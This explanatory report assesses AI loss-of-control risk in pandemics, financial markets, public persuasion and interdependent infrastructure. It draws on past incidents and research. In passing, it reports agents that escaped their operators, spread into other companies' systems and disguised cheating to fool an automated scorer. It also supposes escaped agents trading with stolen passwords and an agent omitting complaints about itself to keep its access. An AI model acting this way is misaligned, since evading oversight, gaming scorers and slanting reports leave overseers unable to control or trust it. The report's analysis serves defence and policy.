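An attempt to cause a pandemic would also probably take months and several failed experiments, which would give defenders more time to stop it. OpenAI's agents were active for less than two weeks before the company stopped them. An AI system attempting to cause a pandemic would have to stay out of its operators' reach for far longer, and it would need a reason to harm the people who keep its computers running. These obstacles make an outbreak caused by a present-day AI system acting alone look very unlikely, and much less likely than one caused by people who use AI.

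Remote automated laboratories could change this more than better advice from chatbots would, because they might replace the skilled people who could refuse to help. Most such laboratories would have legitimate customers, for whom closure would be a serious loss. Chan and colleagues recommend giving AI agents only the permissions they need, logging what they do, and requiring a person to authorise safety-critical steps. Like other human checks, authorisation would help only if the person had the time and knowledge to recognise a dangerous experiment.

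## Could loss of control set off a financial crisis?

An AI system could act almost immediately in finance, whereas starting a pandemic would require waiting for cells to grow. This is because most money and shares are entries in computer records, and firms already let software change those records without human approval. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell within a fraction of a second, so a person monitoring one sees what it has done only afterwards.

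Most of these programs are not AI agents. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published draft guidance titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to the guidance, trading firms and large asset managers use AI for purposes including high-frequency trading, but banks are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. The best evidence about very fast failures therefore comes from older and simpler software.

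### How falling prices force more selling

A fall in prices becomes a financial crisis when banks or funds can't pay what they owe, and lenders stop lending because they don't know who will fail next. Borrowed money is often the reason this happens.

Suppose two funds use the same AI model, which tells both to buy the same share at $100. Each fund has $20 million of its own and borrows $80 million, so it holds $100 million of the share. Its leverage, meaning its holdings divided by its own money, is 5, and its lender allows no more. Bad news then lowers the price by 5 percent. Each fund's holding is now worth $95 million and it still owes $80 million, which leaves only $15 million of its own. At a leverage of 5 it may hold just $75 million, so it has to sell $20 million. In general,

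forced sale = (leverage − 1) × fall in price × value of the holding

which here is 4 × 0.05 × $100 million. If every $10 million of sales lowers the price by 1 percent, the two funds together lower it by another 4 percent, and both have to sell again.

| Price of the share | Only one fund holds it | Both funds hold it |
|---|---|---|
| After the bad news | $95.00 | $95.00 |
| After the first forced sales | $93.10 | $91.20 |
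| After the second | $92.54 | $89.01 |
| When the selling ends | about $92.30 | about $87.30 |

The second fund nearly triples the extra fall, and each fund loses more than half of its own money. If the second fund had used a different model, it might have held something else, or even bought the share when it became cheap.

The example also assumes that buyers keep buying. Many buyers today are trading firms that hold shares for seconds and may switch off their programs when prices behave strangely. If so many of them left that every $10 million of sales lowered the price by 2 percent, the same bad news would push the share price down to about $71 and nearly wipe out both funds.

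An attack on payments or clearing could cause a crisis even if no one had made a bad trade. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees that each gets what the other owes. If it stopped working for a day, banks that were expecting money wouldn't receive it, and they might hold back their own payments until they knew who could still pay. A bank with plenty of assets could then miss a payment because it had no cash that day.

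### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American markets were already nervous on 6 May 2010 because of bad economic news from Europe. That afternoon a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and shares, describe what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

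The investor used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders bought the E-mini contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-mini fell 5 percent in four and a half minutes. By then, orders to buy a popular fund that tracks the same index had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level.

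At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at CME Group's futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Buyers came back and the price began to rise. The investor's program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts and kept selling during the recovery. The pause therefore worked even though nobody had identified or stopped the program.

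The market for individual shares had no such pause. CME Group testified that share prices kept falling steeply after the futures had stopped. It has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but slides from the SEC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. After the market closed, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 percent away from those moments earlier.

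A five-second pause was enough because nothing had happened to the companies, and traders needed only a moment to notice how cheap the contracts were. An advisory committee warned that such a pause might be too short if important news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. It might also fail if most traders were AI agents running on one model, because after the pause they would look at the same data and probably reach the same conclusion as before.

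### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of them. That server still had a program that Knight had not used since 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that program on.

On 1 August, 212 customer orders triggered the program. It was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, and it had never retested the rest of the program. So the server kept sending orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), this led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with some $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion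 of shares short, without owning them. It lost over $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the old program, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to malfunction in the same way.

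No automatic safeguard stopped Knight's trades, which ended when the firm stopped sending orders. The SEC concluded that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

This is discouraging for anyone who relies on staff to stop an AI agent. The old program didn't hide or resist, and it ran on the firm's own machines, yet people who knew those machines well took 45 minutes to stop it and made the problem worse in the process. A fairly simple remedy is a separate system that automatically blocks orders above a set limit. It would have greatly reduced the loss, and it would also work on an AI agent as long as the agent couldn't change it.

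Knight also bore most of the harm. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them, and some other investors got worse prices, but no wider crisis followed. Knight survived with emergency money from investors and merged with another firm the next year.

### What AI traders learn by themselves

Both programs followed fixed rules that people had written. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied programs that learn their own rules. In the study's simulated market, a few traders know what an asset is worth. They trade against less informed investors, some of whom buy and sell at random, while a market maker sets the price. An informed trader who buys too eagerly reveals that information and drives up the price. The informed traders would therefore earn the most together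 if they all held back, but each could earn more in the short run by trading more aggressively than the others.

The researchers gave these traders' decisions to separate learning algorithms that could not communicate. Each algorithm kept a table with an estimated value, Q, for every combination of a situation *s* and an order size *a*. After each trade it updated one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

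Here α is the weight on new experience and ρ is the weight on future profits. At first the algorithms chose many orders at random, and later they nearly always chose the one with the highest value.

In a wide range of markets, the algorithms learned to hold back and earned more than competing traders would. Where there was little random trading, the last price showed whether anyone had traded hard. The algorithms held back while prices were calm and all traded hard for a time after a big move, which made it unprofitable for one of them to trade hard while the others held back. Where there was too much random trading for this, they held back because of a learning error. Large orders sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the algorithms then valued them too low and tried them too rarely to correct the mistake. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the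 second "artificial stupidity".

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was none. He has a point about the word, but other investors lose out whatever the behaviour is called. A more important limit is that the algorithms held back, which is nearly the opposite of what happens in a crash. The study, a working paper that tested simple algorithms in an artificial market, is better evidence that separate AI systems can come to behave the same way without any contact, so a regulator would have no message or agreement to find.

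Experiments on herding are somewhat reassuring. In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System, had language models repeat a classic experiment in which traders get different private hints about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied on their own hints more than people do, so they followed the crowd less, although they could be led to herd when told to maximise profit. But copies of one model that read the same news would in effect get the same hint, and could all sell at once without imitating one another.

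### What central banks and regulators have said

The official warning closest to loss of control came in April 2025, when the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Nobody seems to have caught a model doing this in a real market. The committee also feared that firms using similar models would take similar positions.

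The FSB's final guidance on AI, published in October 2026, strengthened its advice on agents after a series of incidents that included the Hugging Face attack. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's concern that highly autonomous systems may act "outside intended boundaries" and disrupt the systems connected to them.

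Human approval makes sense for a large loan or transfer, but not for each of a million trades, so people would have to approve limits in advance and let software enforce them. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) describes the FSB's June draft guidance as moving in this direction. But a plain limit on order size would be more dependable than an AI monitor, because it wouldn't share the agent's faults. The guidance is also voluntary, and the law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not write it to address the risks of frontier models.

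Regulators worry more about cyberattacks. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk, and that this could undermine confidence across the whole market. The letter, which the FSB (2026) summarised, also warned that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly fall. The FSB added that investors were using more borrowed money in bond and share markets. Borrowing is also what made the two funds in the example so fragile.

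In *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warns that an attack could cause failures at many financial institutions through the software and service providers they share. It says payment disruptions, cash shortages and forced sales could follow. In the IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) add that attack and defence at machine speed may be too fast for any human response.

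The IMF mainly considered people who use AI to carry out attacks. It was somewhat reassured that the most capable models were not yet widely available, though it expected this protection to erode quickly. Limited availability does not protect against a developer's own agents, such as those running on OpenAI's unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. The IMF was also reassured that closed financial software is harder to attack than open-source software, which helps against both human attackers and such agents.

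### Pauses, cancelled trades and emergency loans

After 2010, American regulators introduced pauses for individual shares and later tightened those for the whole market. Trading in all shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent in a day, again at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. These circuit breakers are well suited to a sudden fall that nobody can explain. But a badly designed one can cause panic selling. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after investors rushed to sell before trading was halted.

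Circuit breakers also respond only to prices, so an AI system that blocked payments or altered a bank's records wouldn't trip one. A pause on the New York exchanges also wouldn't stop an agent from selling currencies or cryptocurrencies, which trade in many places around the clock.

Exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices, as they did in 2010, but they do so sparingly. Buyers have less reason to buy during a crash if they fear their trades will be cancelled. In Knight's case, exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Cancellation also requires reliable records of who traded what, and it can't bring back money that has already left the country.

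Central banks can lend to banks that are short of cash, so that they don't have to sell assets. In November 1985 a software fault left the Bank of New York unable to deliver government bonds and collect payment for them. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight, and the problem did not spread. Central banks can also buy assets. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of government bonds in the autumn of 2022, when falling prices forced British pension funds to sell.

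Both rescues worked because officials could tell who needed help and could pay them through a working system. If an attack had corrupted the records, a central bank might not know whether it was lending to a sound bank or a bankrupt one. If an agent was still making ruinous trades in the bank's name, the loan would pay for more of them. Separate offline copies of records would help more here than a larger loan. Bailey's letter also asked firms to make sure they could recover and that their most important suppliers were resilient.

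### Telling a faulty program from a loss of control

The flash crash and Knight's error were failures of ordinary automation. In both, the program ran as coded, and its owner could have disconnected it. Knight's case was closer to a loss of control because its staff couldn't readily stop the orders for 45 minutes, but this was due to their own confusion.

Suppose a bank gives an AI agent a trading account, sees strange losses and withdraws its access. If the trades stop, this was an expensive accident, but if the agent has already used stolen passwords to trade through other brokers, from computers the bank doesn't know about, the bank has lost control of it. The bank's own trading limits no longer restrict the agent, and each broker sees only slightly unusual trades from one customer.

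Many firms could also cause a crash while each kept control of its own agents, as in the example with two funds. Nobody would have chosen the crash, but regulators could still close the market and every firm could still switch off its agents. This would be a large-scale failure of automation rather than a loss of control, and limits on borrowing would do more to prevent it than better alignment would.

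An escaped agent could start trading with only a connection and some money, but causing a crisis would be much harder. Brokers check their customers' identities and usually limit how much they can borrow. Even Knight's unwanted trades did little lasting harm to anyone else. The flash crash was far larger, but prices recovered most of their losses the same day because no bank had lost enough to fail.

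To cause a lasting crisis, an agent would probably have to disable payments or clearing for days, or strike when many firms were already deep in debt. None of the agents that escaped in 2026 is known to have caused an outage like that. Striking when firms were deep in debt would require much less of the agent, because investors would already have built up the debt.

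## Could AI systems mislead the public and decision-makers at scale?

An AI system could cause a bank run without breaking into the bank's computers, by convincing enough customers that the bank was about to fail. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, as warnings spread through group chats and social media. Those warnings were largely true, but false ones could have a similar effect if people believed them.

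Harm to the information domain is serious in itself, because voters who can't tell true reports from false ones can't hold a government to account. An AI system could also influence the other domains by misleading people who already have authority in them.

An AI system might persuade people one at a time, flood public debate with fake people who all seem to agree, or corrupt the information that officials rely on in an emergency. The best evidence is about one-to-one persuasion.

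### AI models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

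| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had paid time for research and could win £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

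The models' main advantage seems to be speed. They wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the models had to write short messages at human speed, they lost their lead over the coached debaters. A messaging service could impose similar limits whatever an AI system was trying to do. Even with those limits, the system would still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion and could hold thousands of conversations at once.

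Their speed let the models make about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Whether the claims were true made little difference. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

Earlier trials suggest that persuasion doesn't require the largest models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. They estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add only about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. But when a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, a small open model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching that of a much larger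 commercial model. An escaped system, or a person with a modest computer, could use the same method.

### How long the effects last, and whether people act on them

In September 2026, the researchers who had tested the debaters asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and what remained could be chance. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, so it deserves a little more caution than the main results. In the 2025 trials, 36 to 42 percent of one model's effect remained after a month. Most of the change in opinion therefore fades, although it is surprising that any remains months after a single short chat.

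A change of opinion also doesn't always lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two trials with 14,779 British adults in which models asked people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one trial and 19.7 in the other. But the approaches that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. The models changed the opinions of unconvinced people, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised.

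An AI system trying to gain access would need someone to act, for example by approving a request, but wouldn't need to change that person's opinions. The petition results are therefore more relevant to loss of control than the debating results. However, signing a petition carries almost no risk, while an employee who approves a suspicious transfer could lose their job. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested small donations to charity. Compared with the control group, people gave an average of about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus after talking to AI and 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser. The researchers detected neither effect when they offered a new bonus about four and a half months later.

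### Crowds of AI personas

False personas could influence people by making an opinion look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes "swarms" of AI agents that maintain identities over time on several platforms. The agents share a goal but write in different styles. They adapt to people's reactions and need little human oversight.

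Some of what the article describes has already happened. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Russian "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. But Schroeder and colleagues also report that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout.

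The article's larger claims are forecasts, which it calls "conditional". In them, one operator runs thousands of personas and tests millions of small variations in their messages. The personas create a false consensus, drive critics out of public life and spread so much doubt about courts and electoral commissions that people accept emergency rule. *Science* published the article in early 2026. That October, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of Mali and Ethiopia, still called such swarms a plausible near-future development.

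The reasoning behind the forecast is sound. The average of many people's judgements is often accurate because their errors cancel out, but this works only if they judge independently. If *n* people's errors each have variance σ² and correlate with one another by ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the errors in 1,000 opinions are independent, their average has a thousandth of the variance of one opinion. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 opinions are about as informative as 10 independent ones, and if a single operator wrote them all, they are only as informative as one. A reader who mistakes that operator's accounts for separate people will greatly overrate their opinions, but only if the reader sees the posts and cares what those people think.

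### Influence operations that used AI, and how far they reached

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes covert networks that the company removed, mostly in the first half of the year. All of them used generative AI in some way, but few seem to have gained much from it. A Russian network invented a think tank, made videos of its imaginary analysts and spent about $6,400 on advertisements. It attracted about 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram. An Israeli operation for hire had 248,000 Instagram followers, but some of them may have been fake because it used automated accounts to make its main accounts look popular.

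The evidence on campaigns run by agents is less clear. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns* cites American officials and security researchers who say that agents opened fake accounts and posted on their own for Iran, China and two Israeli companies. Nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans. Meta probably describes the same network, which it says had 35 accounts and about 79,400 followers. But Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports only that, according to Meta, the operators used AI to create some of the content, such as memes. Meta also said it had not yet seen attackers use agents extensively at scale. The officials, who spoke anonymously, may know more than Meta published, or they may have overstated what the agents did.

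Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that used its model Claude. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real readers responded. Operations reached their widest audiences through state media and established broadcasters. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian operation aired its material daily on an FM radio station. Anthropic removed some operations before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low reach.

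In October 2026 OpenAI reported the most successful influence operation it had yet disrupted. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes how a Russian group hired people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports. The employees apparently did not know who they were working for. Politicians in several countries commented publicly on the group's material, and OpenAI rated the operation 5 on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads beyond the accounts that posted it. The operators' own claims are less reliable, because they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for.

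Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* describes an Iranian operation that placed nearly 100 articles in real publications under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI rated the articles 4 on the scale and the operation's social media comments only 2.

The operations with the widest reach mostly found their audience through broadcasters, editors or local experts. An AI system could try this too, since it can e-mail an article to an editor or pay a researcher. The staff in Latin America are better evidence of this danger than any of the fake crowds. They show that people will do skilled work in good faith for an employer they know very little about, although people, not an AI system, deceived them.

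### Persuasive models and reluctant audiences

The strong results in experiments are compatible with the weak results online because researchers paid participants to hold a conversation, while most people scroll past a stranger's political comment. If 1% of the Iranian accounts' followers had agreed to a 14-minute chat, about 800 people would have taken part. Their votes could matter in a very close election, but only if they lived where the race was close and voted before the chat's effect faded.

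An escaped agent that had to build its own audience would probably have little influence on national opinion, but a widely used chatbot already has an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effects last. If such a model had an unintended aim, it could influence people who come to it for help and perhaps already depend on its advice. It would also be easier to catch than an escaped agent, because anyone could ask it the same questions and compare the answers. That check would fail if the model slanted its answers only for a few selected people.

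### False information in an emergency

Small audiences and fading effects are much less reassuring in an emergency, when a false claim may need to convince only a few people for an hour to do harm. In April 2013, hackers used a single trusted account, the Associated Press's on Twitter, to report explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value within minutes and recovered almost as quickly after the agency denied the story.

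Corrections can also be slow. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a missile warning to people's phones. The governor learned within a few minutes that the warning was false, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

Neither case involved AI, but an AI system could exploit the same weaknesses. Suppose a river is flooding and the rescue coordinators use an AI model to summarise emergency calls and social media posts. An escaped AI agent plants several hundred false reports that a bridge has collapsed, and ambulances start taking a longer route. The coordinators would probably phone a police officer at the bridge to check, but they would have much more trouble checking 40 such claims an hour.

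Counting reports of a rumour wouldn't help an official check it, because hundreds of posts from one source are no better evidence than one. Asking a chatbot might not help either. The former CIA officer Anthony Vinci writes in *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* that the monitoring group NewsGuard counted 3.6 million stories in 2024 from the Pravda network, which he calls Portal Kombat, and found that chatbots regularly repeated the network's claims. An official who used a chatbot to check a rumour could therefore get the same rumour back from what looked like a second source.

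The persuasion experiments are a poor guide to how often officials would be misled. Participants had time to discuss policy with a stranger. Emergency staff, however, work under pressure, though they have colleagues, training and direct lines to people at the scene. Those lines are probably their best protection, as long as they still work and somebody has time to use them.

### What would count as a system seeking influence of its own

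People chose the aims of the operations that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI described, but the Israeli company IntelEye gave an AI model more freedom in an experiment. The Israeli news site Ynet, citing the New York Times, reports that IntelEye bought about 10,000 social media accounts and let AI agents run about 1,000 of them during debates about Israel's election. IntelEye's co-founder said that the model chose the topics and wrote the posts, and that the company was studying how people might misuse a model with weak safeguards. Meta said the activity appeared to be a coordinated attempt to create fake accounts.

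Even if the co-founder is right, this is not a good example of a system seeking influence, because people gave the agents the accounts and set them to work. Some posts supported Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him, so there is no sign that the model had a political aim of its own.

An AI system would be seeking influence of its own if it tried, without being asked, to change what people believed or decided, and the change served some further aim of the system, such as keeping its access. Flattery alone isn't enough, since a model may have learned to flatter only because users rated flattery highly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer when they tried to make their cheating look like honest work, but they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer.

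Suppose a company has an AI agent summarise staff comments about all its software, including the agent itself. If the agent leaves out one complaint about itself, that is probably a mistake, but a mistake is much less likely if it leaves out most of them for a year while reporting complaints about other programs. The company could test this by replacing the agent's name in the complaints with another program's and checking whether they reappear in the summary. It would also have to make sure that neither the agent's instructions nor the comments included a request to protect the agent's reputation.

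## Would a failure in one domain spread to the others?

A failure in one domain can spread to another. For example, a false report can start a bank run, and a power cut can stop card payments. But loss of control would threaten every domain at once only if the first failure kept spreading or one cause damaged several domains separately.

### What makes a failure global

Most failures stay local. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a global catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, and a failure to prevent or limit either of these. After an asteroid impact, for example, dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks the sunlight crops need. People starve if they failed to deflect the asteroid and cannot produce food another way. A regional crop failure has no means of spreading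 worldwide, so it falls far short of a global catastrophe.

A failure could spread through computer networks. Avin and colleagues describe a hypothetical cyberattack that shuts down health services, mines and power plants at the speed of digital communication. The attack on Hugging Face had two of the three parts of such a disaster, since the agents spread across the internet into several companies' systems and OpenAI missed its chances to stop them. The third part, the breakdown of a critical system, did not occur.

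Barrett and colleagues apply the scheme to loss of control and conclude that analysts have to study the AI model, the system around it, and people's ability to intervene in that system. The same agents might have done far more harm on a power company's network than they did at a company that hosts AI models.

### Why linked networks can collapse suddenly

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the computers that control it, in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2010). In the model, each power station needs one computer for its instructions, and each computer needs one station for its electricity. A station or computer keeps working only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network.

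If a storm destroys some of the power stations, the computers they supplied lose power. This cuts other computers off from the main part of their network, so those stop too. The stations that relied on these computers then fail, which isolates more stations, and so on until the damage stops spreading or nothing is left.

For very large networks with random links, the share of nodes (stations or computers) that still work at the end is *P*, where

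one network: P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))

two dependent networks: P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

Here *p* is the share that survives the initial damage and *k* is the average number of links per node. The expression in brackets is the chance that a node still has a link to the main part of its network. For two networks it is squared, because a node and its partner both need such a link. With four links per node, the formulas give these results:

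| Destroyed at the start | Still working at the end, one network | Still working at the end, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually and disappears only after losing 75 percent of its nodes. The dependent networks collapse completely after losing about 39 percent, although nearly a third of their nodes still work just before that point. An operator who saw them survive a loss of 38 percent might easily think a slightly larger loss was safe.

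Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, or nodes with very many links, stop being an advantage when two networks depend on each other. Hubs help a single network withstand random damage, but in a dependent pair, a hub can fail because the node it relies on in the other network has few links and is easily cut off.

The model shows that dependence can cause a sudden collapse, but not that any real power grid or payment system is close to one. Hospitals have generators and mobile phone masts have batteries, so they don't fail the moment the power does. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) also shows that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough nodes rely on the other network. In 2017 Mert Korkali and colleagues compared the simple model with more realistic models of a power grid and its communications. In nearly all of the realistic cases, closer links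 made the grid safer, because better information helped its controllers limit the damage.

### Long chains and common causes

Suppose an escaped AI agent causes a regional power cut. Say the chance that it outlasts the banks' generators is 0.5, the chance that national payments then fail is 0.3, the chance that shortages lead to serious unrest is 0.2, and the chance that an alarmed government then mistakes a technical fault for a nuclear attack is 0.1. (All the numbers in this example and the next are invented.) The chance of the whole chain is

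0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.003

or 3 in 1,000. As with the six steps of the general threat model, the whole chain is much less likely than any one step. But there may be many such chains, and 100 independent ones with the same probability would give about a 26 percent chance that at least one was completed.

Now suppose that five systems, one in each domain, each have a 1 percent chance of failing this year. If they fail independently, the chance that all five do is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. But if there is also a 0.1 percent chance of some event that disables all five, the total is

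0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.001

The shared event makes a joint failure 10 million times more likely. Halving the chance of that event would halve the risk, while making each system ten times more reliable would hardly change it, because nearly all the risk comes from the shared event.

People who disagree about whether all five systems could fail at once mainly disagree about whether the failures could have a common cause. The idea seems absurd if it means five separate accidents, but it may not if one capable attacker could cause them all. A common cause could also be something that many organisations share, such as an electricity supply, a cloud computing provider or an AI model.

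### Where real failures stopped

On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread by itself and scrambled the data on the computers it reached. They had hidden it in an update to M.E.Doc, tax software used by many Ukrainian businesses. NotPetya hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and hospitals, and staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. It also spread to foreign companies. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The drug company Merck had to borrow vaccine doses from an American government stockpile, partly because the attack had disrupted its production. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

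NotPetya mostly spread inside networks it had already entered and didn't scan the whole internet for targets, so many companies without links to Ukraine escaped. Maersk was also lucky that a power cut in Ghana had taken one of its machines offline before the attack, because that machine held the only surviving copy of the database it needed to control access to its network.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update by mistake, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and broadcasters in many countries. The update couldn't copy itself or run on other operating systems, so the crashes didn't spread further once CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. Repairs took longer because staff had to restart many of the machines by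 hand, but nearly all were working again within ten days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in the meantime.

NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update mainly caused common-cause failures, in which most victims failed because they ran the same software. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascade. Rising voltage made generators disconnect automatically to prevent damage, which pushed the voltage up further, and more than 50 million people lost power within about half a minute. Trains stopped, card payments failed, and mobile networks went down as their batteries ran out. Several people died, some from the fumes of backup generators.

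The cascade ended at the French border, where automatic equipment cut the connecting lines. Engineers restarted the grid using hydroelectric plants and electricity from France and Morocco, and had restored most of the supply by the next morning.

Repairing the original fault doesn't always end a cascade. On 20 October 2025, two copies of a program at Amazon's cloud computing business got out of step and erased the internet address of an important database service. Engineers restored the address in about three hours, but other services had built up a backlog of failed work, and full recovery took roughly another 12 hours. Customers of some British banks couldn't use their accounts, and the messaging service Signal went down, even though Amazon's problem was mostly limited to one group of data centres in Virginia.

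All four failures spread from one sector to others, and people recovered from all of them within days or weeks. None led to a lasting financial crisis, a pandemic or a nuclear alert. This is good evidence that ordinary failures tend to stop, but weaker evidence about an AI system that is trying to keep going, because such a system might get around the limits that stopped several of these failures.

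### What researchers know about AI in critical infrastructure

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 226 sources on frontier AI in critical infrastructure for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Of these, 157 covered new abilities for attackers and defenders, but only 23 covered how failures spread between systems. The researchers call the evidence on spread "comparatively sparse", partly because such failures are hard to observe. They excluded speculative discussions that gave no concrete route from an AI system to the harm.

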